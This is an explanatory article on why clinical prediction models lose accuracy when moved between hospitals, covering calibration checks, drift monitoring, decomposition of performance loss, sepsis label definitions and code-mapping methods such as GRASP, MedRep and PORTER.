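Measures of distance between patient groups may be more reliable for choosing between models than for predicting a loss of performance. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* compared training groups with a target group, using only summary data about the target group. The model trained on the most similar group was also the best calibrated in the target group.

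### Two hospitals that no input check can tell apart

Inputs can also look the same while their relationship with the outcome differs. In the invented pneumonia example, suppose the model uses only admission records, and these are identical at hospitals A and B. Hospital A sends all patients with asthma to intensive care, as the source hospital does, and their risk of death is 5%. Hospital B keeps them on an ordinary ward, where their risk is 15%.

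| | Patients with asthma | Deaths predicted by the model | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 50 | 150 |

An input-only check uses only the source data and the target hospital's inputs. Both are the same for A and B, so the check must give the same result for both. An alarm would be false in A, and no alarm would miss the error in B. This is true of any calculation that uses only these data, so a better classifier or distance measure would not help.

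Real hospitals never have identical records, but the argument also works if A and B draw their patients at random from the same population. Any check then has the same probability of raising an alarm in both hospitals. If it gives a false alarm in A 5% of the time, it will detect the error in B only 5% of the time.

Adding inputs can make a particular mismatch detectable. If the records also showed who went to intensive care, a check could tell A from B. But the hospitals could still differ in something else that affects survival and isn't in the records, such as the quality of nursing.

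Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that a test for case-mix shift assumes the same inputs still imply the same risk. Hospitals usually can't verify this from the inputs alone. Testing whether the relationship between inputs and risk has changed requires outcomes, as calibration tests do.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

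Some methods estimate a model's accuracy in the target system before any outcomes are available there, but they must assume something about how the outcomes relate to the inputs.

One method assumes a pure case-mix shift. It takes source patients, whose outcomes are known, and gives each a weight so that together they resemble the target patients:

weight = how common such patients are in the target system ÷ how common they are in the source system

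Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of patients over 80 and 10% of younger patients. If 10% of source patients are over 80, its error rate in the source system is 11%. If 30% of target patients are over 80, weighting each older source patient by 3 and each younger one by 0.78 gives an estimated error rate of 13% in the target system. When there are many inputs, a classifier trained to distinguish source patients from target patients can supply the weights.

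The method also requires source patients who resemble each kind of target patient. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), standard weighting can be unstable when data are limited. If a classifier can almost always tell the systems apart, as in the injury data, few source patients resemble the target patients, and those few may get very large weights.

Developers can use the same weights to train a model for the target system. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that models generally did worse at other hospitals and inputs differed between hospitals. Correcting for the difference in inputs hardly improved the predictions. Either something other than case mix caused most of the loss in performance, or the weights were too imprecise to correct it.

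If only the prevalence has changed, a hospital can work out the new prevalence from the share of patients the model flags. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. In the target hospital, it flags 17% of all patients. If the prevalence is p, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.17, so p is 10%. The hospital can then use this figure to correct the predicted risks. But if the hospital's staff enter a code the model uses more freely, the model will flag more patients and the estimated prevalence will be too high.

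Analysts can also calculate an expected AUC from the predicted risks alone. The calculation assumes that the model is well calibrated in the target system, but the hospital often wants to find out whether it is.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that raises an alarm instead of estimating accuracy. D3M creates many slightly different versions of the model, all of which fit the source data. For each batch of new patients, it finds the version that disagrees most often with the main model. If the hospital accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, D3M raises an alarm when this disagreement is greater than in 95% of similar batches from the source system.

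D3M is meant to ignore harmless changes, which ordinary input tests also detect. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on several datasets, including one from internal medicine wards, and report few false alarms when a change did no harm. Their mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of change. The model versions would disagree equally often in hospitals A and B, so D3M could not distinguish the two hospitals.

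### Monitoring in hospitals

A change in care or recording often alters the inputs too, so input checks can still detect some harmful changes. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for such monitoring in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The monitor was tested on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. It used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare the model's outputs for different groups of patients. Comparing outputs makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in the data that don't affect the model's predictions.

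The monitor detected changes in one hospital's use of BNP and D-dimer tests, the blood tests doctors use to look for heart failure and blood clots. The changes coincided with a fall of 0.12 in the AUC for patients with respiratory disease. The monitor detected no change when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test, which shows heart damage. It also found no difference for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but checking 14 days at a time revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

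The monitor also detected a shift when a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the opposite direction. The results can differ by direction because the two comparisons used the outputs of different models.

Subasri and colleagues got the best results from updating the model when they used a significance threshold of 1%. A hospital that ran a test every day at that threshold would average three or four false alarms a year.

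Counting missing data may be nearly as useful as these more complicated tests. Kopanitsa followed the four AI systems for 18 to 24 months without any change to the models. In the system that predicted transfer to intensive care, the AUC fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.78 after the first six months. The calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.71. In all four systems, calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing, but was almost unrelated to changes in patient demographics. Missing inputs and data delays appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration. The study covers only one organisation and can't show that the missing data caused the loss, but a hospital could count missing inputs every day with little effort.

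*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. At one trust, the monitoring system flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, and the paper reports that 90% of these had real quality problems, such as poor patient positioning. The number flagged is a poor measure of whether the images had changed, because the threshold is set in a way that would flag nearly 10% of images in any collection.

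The system also tracked how often the products reported each abnormality. Luis and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at about 5% for each chart and did not correct for the number of charts. With 20 charts, one false alarm would be expected. The system raised four alarms across the two products, so some may have been due to chance.

An alarm threshold that works for one group of patients can fail for another. *KAISEN* (2026) tested an alarm for clinical risk models in 48 runs, 16 in each of three cohorts, with an artificial change in each run. At the middle of three thresholds, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, while seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The paper recommends no default threshold and advises setting one on stable data from the population where the model will be used. The hospital would need outcomes to know that the model was working properly during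 that stable period.

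## When accuracy falls, how can the cause be found?

Once a hospital has outcomes for its own patients, it can measure a model's errors directly. In the invented pneumonia example, hospital B would see 150 deaths among its patients with asthma where the model had predicted 50. That difference alone doesn't identify the cause, but examining how errors vary between patients can rule out some causes.

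### Calibration intercept and slope

Analysts often summarise calibration with a small regression. They convert each predicted risk into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and fit

logit P(Y=1) = a + b × (model's log-odds)

where the left side is the log-odds of the actual outcome. A well-calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. The calibration slope is b. For the calibration intercept, analysts usually fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall.

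A negative calibration intercept means that the predicted risks are too high. If the intercept is −0.69, the actual odds are half the predicted odds, so patients with a predicted risk of 20% have an actual risk of 11%. When the slope is close to 1, this pattern fits a prevalence shift, but also better care for everyone or a stricter definition of the outcome.

A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of 19%, and those with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of 67%. The cause usually suspected is overfitting, in which the model has learned accidental patterns from its training sample. Overfitting would also lower the slope for new patients in the source system, so analysts should check there first. If the slope is low only in the target system, the inputs are probably less predictive of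 the outcome there, perhaps because staff enter codes less reliably. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too moderate.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for narrowed coronary arteries that overestimated risk in Innsbruck, Austria. The intercept was −1.04, which means that the predicted odds were about 2.8 times too high, and the slope was 0.63. The disease affected 31% of the patients in the training data and 44% of those in Innsbruck, a difference that would be expected to make the model underestimate risk. Correcting for prevalence would have multiplied the predicted odds by 1.75 and made the predictions worse. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration but didn't reveal what had gone wrong.

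The slope alone doesn't show whether a model is well calibrated. A model that overestimates every patient's odds by a factor of two still has a slope of exactly 1, but Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration. Even when the intercept and slope are both good, the model may have errors that cancel out. A calibration curve, which plots actual against predicted risk, can show some of these errors, but Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues suggest having at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it.

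Calibration is also more informative when considered with the AUC. Van Amsterdam argues that testing a prognostic model on different patients should change its AUC but not its calibration, so a change in AUC is no cause for concern, but a marked change in calibration is worth investigating. If neither changes, the two groups of patients were probably similar, and the test shows little about how the model would perform on different patients. This reasoning fails for inputs that are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so a change in the number of smokers can alter the model's calibration as well as its AUC.

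### The benchmark AUC

The benchmark AUC is the AUC the model would have in the target patients if all its predicted risks were correct. It shows how much of a fall in AUC comes from the target patients being more alike.

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) explains how to calculate the AUC a model would have in the target patients if its predicted risks were correct. A computer randomly gives each target patient an artificial outcome, using the model's predicted risk as the probability. It then calculates the model's AUC for these artificial outcomes, repeats this at least 100 times and averages the results.

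Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 in the source system and 0.72 in the target system, where its benchmark is 0.77. The fall from 0.80 to 0.77 would have happened even if the model were perfectly correct, so the analyst attributes that 0.03 to case mix. The other 0.05 comes from changes in how the predictors relate to the outcome or in how the data are recorded.

This division is only approximate. If staff in the target system enter fewer codes, patients' records will differ less even if their illnesses vary as much as ever. The benchmark will then fall, and the analyst will wrongly attribute the fall to case mix. The benchmark also depends on the model's own predictions, so it will be too high if those predictions are too extreme.

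Refitting the model on target patients, with the same inputs, helps to explain the remaining 0.05 of the drop. If the refitted model reaches 0.77 on new patients, the inputs are informative enough and the old weights were wrong. If it stays at 0.72, the inputs are less predictive of the outcome in the target system.

Nieboer and colleagues applied these measures to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied its training data. They tested it in 14 other studies, including these four:

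| Study | Observed AUC | Benchmark AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, the lower AUC was mostly due to case mix. The patients in HIT I varied more than those in the original trial and should have been easier to rank, but the AUC was only slightly higher. The model's weights were wrong for these patients, and refitting the weights raised the AUC to 0.79. In PHARMOS, refitting raised the AUC by only 0.02, so the inputs seem to have been less informative. In APOE, the inputs predicted death better than the model's weights implied.

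Differences in case mix, the range of patients a model is used on, can explain a substantial part of a loss in accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 article on validation cites a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, in which the median AUC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. They had taken part in clinical trials, which tend to select similar people.

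### Comparing the original model with a local one

Refitting can also show which relationships differ. If asthma lowers the predicted risk in the original model and raises it in the refitted one, the analyst has reason to compare how the two hospitals treat patients with asthma. For models without readable weights, the analyst can vary one input at a time and compare how the two models' predictions change.

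Correlated codes make this comparison unstable. Suppose nearly every patient with a code for type 2 diabetes also has one for metformin. The original model adds 0.6 to the log-odds for diabetes and 0.2 for metformin, while the refitted model adds 0.1 and 0.7. The individual weights differ, but both models add 0.8 for a patient with both codes. Only the few patients with just one of the codes provide information about how to split the 0.8, so the split depends largely on chance. Models fitted to two halves of the same hospital's data might differ as much. Comparing the combined effect of related codes is safer.

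Analysts can also put both systems' records into one regression and test whether each input's effect differs between the systems. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, using simulated data in which one input's effect had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 and another's from 0.5 to 0.4. The regression detected both changes, although the second was too small to matter for the model's accuracy.

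### Dividing the loss

Other methods divide the loss of accuracy itself between changed inputs and changed relationships. In the earlier weighting example, a model was wrong for 10% of patients under 80 and 20% of older ones. Older patients made up 10% of the original system and 30% of the target system, which should have raised the model's overall error rate from 11% to 13%. Suppose local outcomes show that the model is wrong for 30% of the older patients in the target system, which makes its overall error rate there 16%.

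By that calculation, the different patients account for 2 points of the increase and the changed relationship for the other 3. But the analyst could just as well combine the source system's patients with the target system's error rates. That gives an error rate of 12%, so the changed relationship accounts for 1 point and the different patients for 4. The split depends on which change is applied first because the target system has more older patients and the model is also wrong about them more often than in the source system.

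One solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the results over every possible order. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes another, which compares the model's error rates in the two systems on a shared mix of the kinds of patients found in both. If a kind of patient makes up a share p of the source system's patients and q of the target system's, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to p × q ÷ (p + q). In the example, the shared mix is 84% younger and 16% older patients. The model's error rate is 11.6% in the source system and 13.2% in the target system, so the changed relationship accounts for 1.6 points.

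| Method | Points from different patients | Points from changed relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Change the patients first | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Change the relationship first | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Shared mix | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The changed relationship thus accounts for 20% to 60% of the same loss, depending on the method. Such a percentage means little unless the analyst also says how it was calculated.

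All these methods need outcomes from both systems and enough similar patients in each. To find similar patients, Cai and colleagues use a classifier that predicts which system a record came from, and give most weight to patients whose records it can't confidently classify. Data like the European injury records would include few such patients.

### Mortality models in American intensive care units

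Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used data from 70,126 stays at 179 American hospitals to look for the variables behind such differences. Their models predicted death in hospital from 14 inputs, including age, vital signs and blood tests. They trained a model at each of the ten largest hospitals and tested it at the others, using the same number of patients from each hospital.

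The AUC fell by a median of 0.018. It fell by more than 0.065 in a quarter of the tests and rose by more than 0.032 in another quarter. The median calibration slope was 0.85. For the model from the hospital with the most patients, where mortality was unusually low, the AUC fell by a median of 0.087.

When the team grouped the hospitals into four regions, the median loss of AUC between regions was only 0.001 and the median slope was 0.97. Combining hospitals may have helped by making the training data more varied. But the regional models also had about three times as many training patients, which would reduce overfitting by itself.

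To find out which variables differed, the team used an algorithm that builds a causal graph, a diagram of which variables seem to influence which others. The algorithm checks which variables remain associated when others are held constant, and it allows for unrecorded causes. All 14 inputs differed between hospitals, but the graph linked the hospital directly to only seven of them: age, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory measures. It also linked the hospital directly to race, which the models did not use. The other differences followed from these. A hospital's region, size and teaching status explained only part of the variation.

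The graph shows where the data differ, but not how much each difference reduced accuracy. The overall distance between two hospitals' data, measured by MMD, correlated only weakly with the loss of performance. This is another reason to doubt the correlation of 0.95 that Song and colleagues found across five health systems in their kidney study.

The team also compared the models' false negative rates, meaning the share of the patients who died whose predicted risk was below a set threshold. They compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with everyone else. The rates typically differed by about 9 percentage points, and either group could have the higher rate. A model's AUC and calibration gave little indication of the size of this difference. The typical difference between regions was 4 points.

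Some of these differences are probably due to chance. One hospital had only 74 patients in the combined minority group, and at typical mortality rates three to seven of them would have died. But the graph also linked race directly to nine inputs, four of which also differed between hospitals. The team points out that race often stands in for differences in living conditions and care, so the same measurement could indicate a different risk for the same group in another hospital.

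### From a list of differences to a cause

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) used the same database to estimate how much each difference contributed to a fall in accuracy. Given a causal graph, the method treats each variable's dependence on its causes as a separate mechanism. It switches these mechanisms from source to target in every combination, then uses the Shapley value to divide the fall in accuracy among them.

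The causal graph prevents the method from counting the same change twice. If the target patients are older, their blood pressures will probably differ too. When the graph shows that age affects blood pressure, the method attributes both differences to age. The data alone often can't show which variable affects the other, so the analyst has to specify this in the graph.

The team trained a mortality model on patients from Midwestern hospitals and tested it on 250 patients from the South. They had removed some of the older patients from the training data to create a difference with a known cause. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in prediction error to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the gap by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients. This is encouraging, but the 29.5% estimate could not be checked against a correct value,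 because the regions also differed in other ways.

The method assumes that the graph is correct, that it includes every relevant variable, that the mechanisms change independently, and that the source data include patients like those in the target system. The second assumption is doubtful because the database doesn't record, for example, hospitals' budgets or how busy they were, and either could affect both care and survival.

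*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not require a full causal graph. The analyst only has to separate background variables, such as age, from later ones, such as diagnoses. The method then measures how well a hypothetical change in each later variable would explain why the model's accuracy falls more for some patients than for others.

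SHIFT, the main method in the 2025 paper by Singh, Xia and colleagues, looks for a sizeable subgroup of patients for whom the model's accuracy has fallen by more than the hospital would accept. It then tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the fall. The team used it on a readmission model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy had fallen by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the patients.

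SHIFT identified the number of earlier emergency department visits as the most likely cause. Both this input and its relationship with readmission appeared to have changed. The researchers checked how each hospital's data had been prepared and found that the visits had been extracted differently. After they corrected this, the test no longer showed a significant loss of accuracy from changed inputs. Without the check, they might have concluded that the hospitals' patients used emergency care differently.

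SHIFT keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. Data from only a few patients can rule out very few variables, so a small hospital may be left with a long list of possible explanations.

### When the outcome label is to blame

A model can also seem to lose accuracy because the target system defines the outcome differently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They compared the same model's scores with three definitions of sepsis:

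| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, for reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis, although the hospitals, patients and model were the same. If one hospital had used SEP-1 and another the Adult Sepsis Event, the model would have seemed to transfer badly.

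The definitions differ partly in how much they depend on treatment. The version of SEP-1 in this study is based on signs of inflammation and failing organs. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event also use blood cultures and antibiotics as signs that doctors suspected an infection. A hospital that gives antibiotics more readily could therefore record more sepsis under these two definitions, even if its patients are no sicker.

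Coders choose billing codes after the hospital stay, when the diagnosis is clearer. Dutta and colleagues cite tests of Epic's first sepsis model in which the AUC was 0.83 with diagnosis codes, 0.77 with Sepsis-3 and, in the Michigan test, 0.63 with a definition based on SEP-1. The tests took place in different hospitals, so the definition may explain only part of the variation. A review of many models, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, also found higher AUCs with diagnosis codes than with Sepsis-3. The review suggests that Sepsis-3 is harder to predict because it identifies patients earlier in their illness.

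Even a single definition can be interpreted in different ways. Sepsis-3, for example, doesn't specify exactly when sepsis begins. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, trained three types of model on intensive care records from Boston, using three possible starting times. The best type had an AUC of 0.869 when sepsis began with the suspicion of infection, 0.832 when it began with organ failure, and 0.829 when it began with whichever came first. The worst type had an AUC of 0.844 when sepsis began with the suspicion of infection, which was higher than the best type's AUC with either of the other starting times.

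Part of this effect came from the choice of patients. The team excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, so the excluded patients differed between starting times. When the team applied the strictest exclusions to every starting time, the highest AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.851.

A label can also make a model look better than it is. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler point out in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) that if a rule defines sepsis from certain measurements, a model given those measurements can simply learn the rule. It will then do perfectly on data labelled in the same way, but fail in a hospital where some of the measurements are missing.

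Hospitals can apply the same definition of a condition and still produce different labels, because they differ in which patients they test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) explains that some definitions of sepsis require a blood culture, so a patient who never has one counts as free of sepsis. Suppose 100 patients in a hospital have sepsis but doctors test only 50 of them. A model that perfectly predicts the true risk would predict 100 cases, but the records would show at most 50, so its calibration intercept would wrongly suggest that it overestimates the risk.

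*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) addresses this problem using American intensive care records, in which some outcomes are known only for patients whose doctors ordered a particular laboratory test. It tested a model from one hospital at three others. Correcting only for differences between the hospitals' patients, or only for selective testing, could give a wrong estimate of the model's performance. Correcting for both gave the least biased estimates. Any correction for selective testing still requires an assumption about the results that untested patients would have had.

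### Medicine or recording?

Feng and colleagues list several possible reasons why the relationship between an input and an outcome changes. The risk itself, the measurement errors or the definition of the outcome may differ, or the model may lack a variable that helps predict the outcome. Their method can identify the input involved, but not the reason for the change.

In the invented example of two coding rules, 6% of patients with the code died in system A and 14% in system B. Any of these methods could show that the relationship between the code and death had changed. A causal graph would not help explain the change if it included the code but not the severity of the disease.

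Chart review could identify the cause. Reviewers would read a random sample of charts from both systems, including charts of patients without the code, and apply the same definition to every patient. If they found that system A's coders had assigned the code to mild cases and system B's had not, and that equally ill patients died equally often in both systems, the difference would come from coding. If severely ill patients died more often in one system, the reviewers would look for a difference in treatment, or in something about the patients that their definition had missed.

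The sample has to be large enough to answer the question. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 random records to check that their software applied the sepsis definitions correctly. A sample of that size can reveal a programming mistake, but it is far too small to compare death rates between two hospitals.

Charts also have gaps, because local staff write them and may not record a condition they never looked for. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting independent measurements. They could, for example, give the same blood test to every patient in a sample from each hospital, whether or not a doctor would have ordered it, and take deaths from a national register. This is expensive, so it makes sense to use the statistical methods first to decide which patients to study. If most of the loss of accuracy occurs in patients over 80 with a heart failure code, researchers can concentrate on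 that age group, with and without the code.

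## What makes a model transfer better?

A remedy helps only if it addresses the reason a model lost accuracy. If the target hospital uses different codes, translating them will help. But if it uses the same codes and treats patients differently, for example by keeping pneumonia patients with asthma on an ordinary ward, translation will change nothing and the model has to learn from local outcomes.

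However, an improvement doesn't always confirm the suspected cause. A new method may do better in the new system because it can process more of the local codes, or because it is a stronger model everywhere. Testing it in the source system as well can help show which. The original model can already process the codes there, so an improvement of the same size in both systems probably has little to do with the codes.

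### What code mapping preserves and loses

OMOP gives each diagnosis, drug, test and procedure a standard concept number. Once a hospital has mapped its codes to these numbers, it can run a model trained on another hospital's OMOP records. But two hospitals may still choose different numbers for much the same thing. *MedRep* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 mg of aspirin, which has separate numbers for a tablet, a capsule, an oral solution and a tablet made by Pfizer. A code model trained only on the tablet's number will treat the capsule as unknown. The differences between countries can be much larger. A drug such as paracetamol may have one code in American data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan, according to *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025).

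Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, measured what is lost when a hospital's codes are mapped to a model's vocabulary. They used CLMBR, the model pretrained on Stanford's records, at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. CLMBR's vocabulary has 26,249 codes, while the hospital's OMOP database contains hundreds of thousands of concepts. When a concept was missing from the vocabulary, the team looked for an equivalent or a more general one, going up at most three levels in the hierarchy.

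| Type of record | Italian codes matched to a code CLMBR knows |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 98% |
| Procedures | 75% |
| Laboratory measurements | 69% |
| Drugs | 36% |

The figure for diagnoses probably overstates how much information was preserved, because a match with a more general concept counts as a success. The figure for drugs is probably low because drug codes are very detailed and Europe and the United States use different standards.

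The team used CLMBR to turn each patient's record into an embedding, then trained models on local data to predict how long the patient would stay. The best of these explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay (measured on a logarithmic scale), compared with 68.5% for the best model that counted codes. In rehabilitation and oncology, counting codes worked slightly better. These results show that CLMBR's embeddings are usable in Italy, but the team didn't measure how much accuracy was lost in the mapping. That would require comparing the mapped codes with the full set of Italian ones in the same kind of model.

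Even a perfect mapping translates only the names of codes. In the invented example of two coding rules, it would leave the code unchanged, although patients with that code have a much higher risk of death in one system than in the other. *ClinVec* warns that models often learn patterns specific to one health system because many codes are entered for operational reasons.

### GRASP

Another approach gives the model a written description of each code. A language model gives "type 2 diabetes mellitus" and "diabetes mellitus type II" similar embeddings, so a model trained on one can also process the other. Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues used this idea in a method called GRASP (*Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, 2026). They trained it on 391,921 UK Biobank participants and tested it, without further training, on 253,991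 people in the Finnish study FinnGen and 386,755 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York.

The first step uses no patient data. An OpenAI language model turns the description of each OMOP concept into an embedding, and the team stores the results in a table. A hospital can then look up the embeddings without sending any records to OpenAI.

GRASP next replaces each diagnosis, procedure and drug in a person's history with its embedding. A transformer processes the history and produces a score for each of 21 diseases and for death from any cause. The team ignored outcomes in the first two years so that the model would rely less on conditions closely related to the disease it was predicting.

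Finally, a Cox model, a standard method for predicting when an event will happen, combines the score with age and sex:

rate of disease at time t = baseline rate at time t × exp(weighted sum of score, age and sex)

The weighted sum determines how people rank, and the baseline rate determines how high their risks are overall. If a disease's baseline rate is twice as high in Finland as in Britain, a model with the British baseline can rank Finns correctly but predict half their true rate. GRASP therefore needs recalibration for a new population.

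The team measured ranking with the C-index, which resembles the AUC but takes timing into account. *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, a trade-press summary of the study, reports that GRASP improved the C-index in UK Biobank by an average of 0.081 over age and sex alone, compared with 0.069 for the same kind of transformer with a random embedding for each code and 0.078 for a gradient boosting model. GRASP was not significantly better than either model for any single outcome.

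GRASP had a clearer advantage abroad. Its average improvement over age and sex was 88% larger than that of models without language embeddings in Finland, and 47% larger at Mount Sinai. The advantage was statistically significant for 12 of the 22 outcomes in Finland and 5 at Mount Sinai.

This is good evidence that the descriptions help with transfer itself. The transformer with random embeddings had a similar design, and in Britain GRASP's improvement was only 17% larger than that model's. GRASP's predictions also agreed better with genetic risk scores for 62% of the diseases. Coding practice can't change a person's DNA, so GRASP probably learned more than how hospitals record disease.

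Mapping still helped. At Mount Sinai, GRASP improved the C-index over age and sex by 0.056 when diagnoses were mapped to OMOP and by 0.036 when it used the hospital's original American ICD-10 codes. Performance was worse with the original codes for 9 of the 22 outcomes. The descriptions preserved about two thirds of the benefit without mapping, while the gradient boosting model could not use the unmapped codes.

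### Turning the whole record into text

GRASP uses a language model to represent single codes. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to represent the whole record. They wrote out each patient's record as a plain list of descriptions, keeping only the most recent entry for each code. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose model, converted the list into one embedding, and a logistic regression trained on local outcomes estimated the patient's risk from that embedding.

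At Stanford, this method and CLMBR had the same average AUC, 0.769, although CLMBR was pretrained on Stanford's records. A gradient boosting model that counted codes did slightly better than both, at 0.777.

The team then predicted death, hospital admission and 23 diseases in UK Biobank. CLMBR knew only 7,969 of the 50,702 codes there, or 16%. To see how much this mattered, the team also tested Qwen on just those codes:

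| Model | Codes available | Average AUC in UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| CLMBR | 16% | 0.736 |
| Qwen | The same 16% | 0.743 |
| Qwen | All | 0.751 |

Qwen's total advantage over CLMBR was 0.015. About half remained when both models had the same codes, so vocabulary can't explain that half. The other half came from the additional codes. Both parts are small and uncertain, and Qwen was significantly better for only 6 of the 25 outcomes, or 2 when both models had the same codes. Losing 84% of the codes made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because CLMBR's vocabulary included many of the most common ones.

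Using a large language model in this way is also slow. Processing the Stanford test data took almost 22 hours with Qwen, compared with six minutes with CLMBR.

### MedRep

In MedRep, Kim and colleagues added knowledge about how medical concepts are related. A language model writes a short description of each of 7.6 million OMOP concepts, and a smaller one turns the descriptions into embeddings. MedRep then adjusts the embeddings using the links between concepts in OMOP, with a penalty to keep them from losing information from the descriptions.

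The team put these fixed embeddings into BEHRT, replacing the ones it would normally learn from patients. They trained BEHRT on records from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC and tested it at Stanford without any further training. This is a harder test than the one in UK Biobank, where the models learned from local outcomes. These are the average AUCs for nine prediction tasks:

| Embeddings used in BEHRT | Boston | Stanford |
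|---|---|---|
| Learned from Boston patients | 0.791 | 0.710 |
| Descriptions only | 0.843 | 0.788 |
| Descriptions and links (MedRep) | 0.844 | 0.798 |

MedRep raised the AUC by 0.088 at Stanford, but also by about 0.05 in Boston, where ordinary BEHRT had learned the codes from local patients. More than half of the improvement at Stanford may therefore come from a stronger model. The rest could come from better handling of unfamiliar codes. The links between concepts made almost no difference in Boston and a small one at Stanford.

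### PORTER and the same patients under different names

Moving a model to another hospital changes the patients and their care as well as the codes that name events. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the names by renaming the events in the same patients' records.

PORTER processes a record one event at a time. A medical language model, which stays unchanged during training, turns the event's description into an embedding. If the event has a numerical result, a separate part of PORTER adjusts the embedding according to where the result lies relative to the normal range, with 0 for the lower limit and 1 for the upper. Suppose the normal range for glucose is 4 to 6 mmol/L in one hospital and 72 to 108 mg/dL in another. Results of 5 in the first hospital and 90 in the second would both become 0.5, so the difference in units disappears. A transformer then learns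 to predict the next event from the sequence of embeddings.

PORTER was pretrained on data from 2.1 million patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, using OMOP's names for events. It was then tested with the hospital's own names, which had only two descriptions in common with the OMOP set. It was also tested in Boston. In every test, a simple last layer was trained on local outcomes while the rest of the model stayed fixed.

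| Model | Toronto, OMOP names | Toronto, hospital's names | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER with random embeddings | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| PORTER without numerical results | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.804 |
| Fixed list of codes | 0.884 | Could not run | 0.810 |
| Fixed list, pretrained on the test setting's own codes | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.848 |

The figures are average AUCs for 74 tasks in Toronto and 36 in Boston, so the Boston column is not directly comparable with the others.

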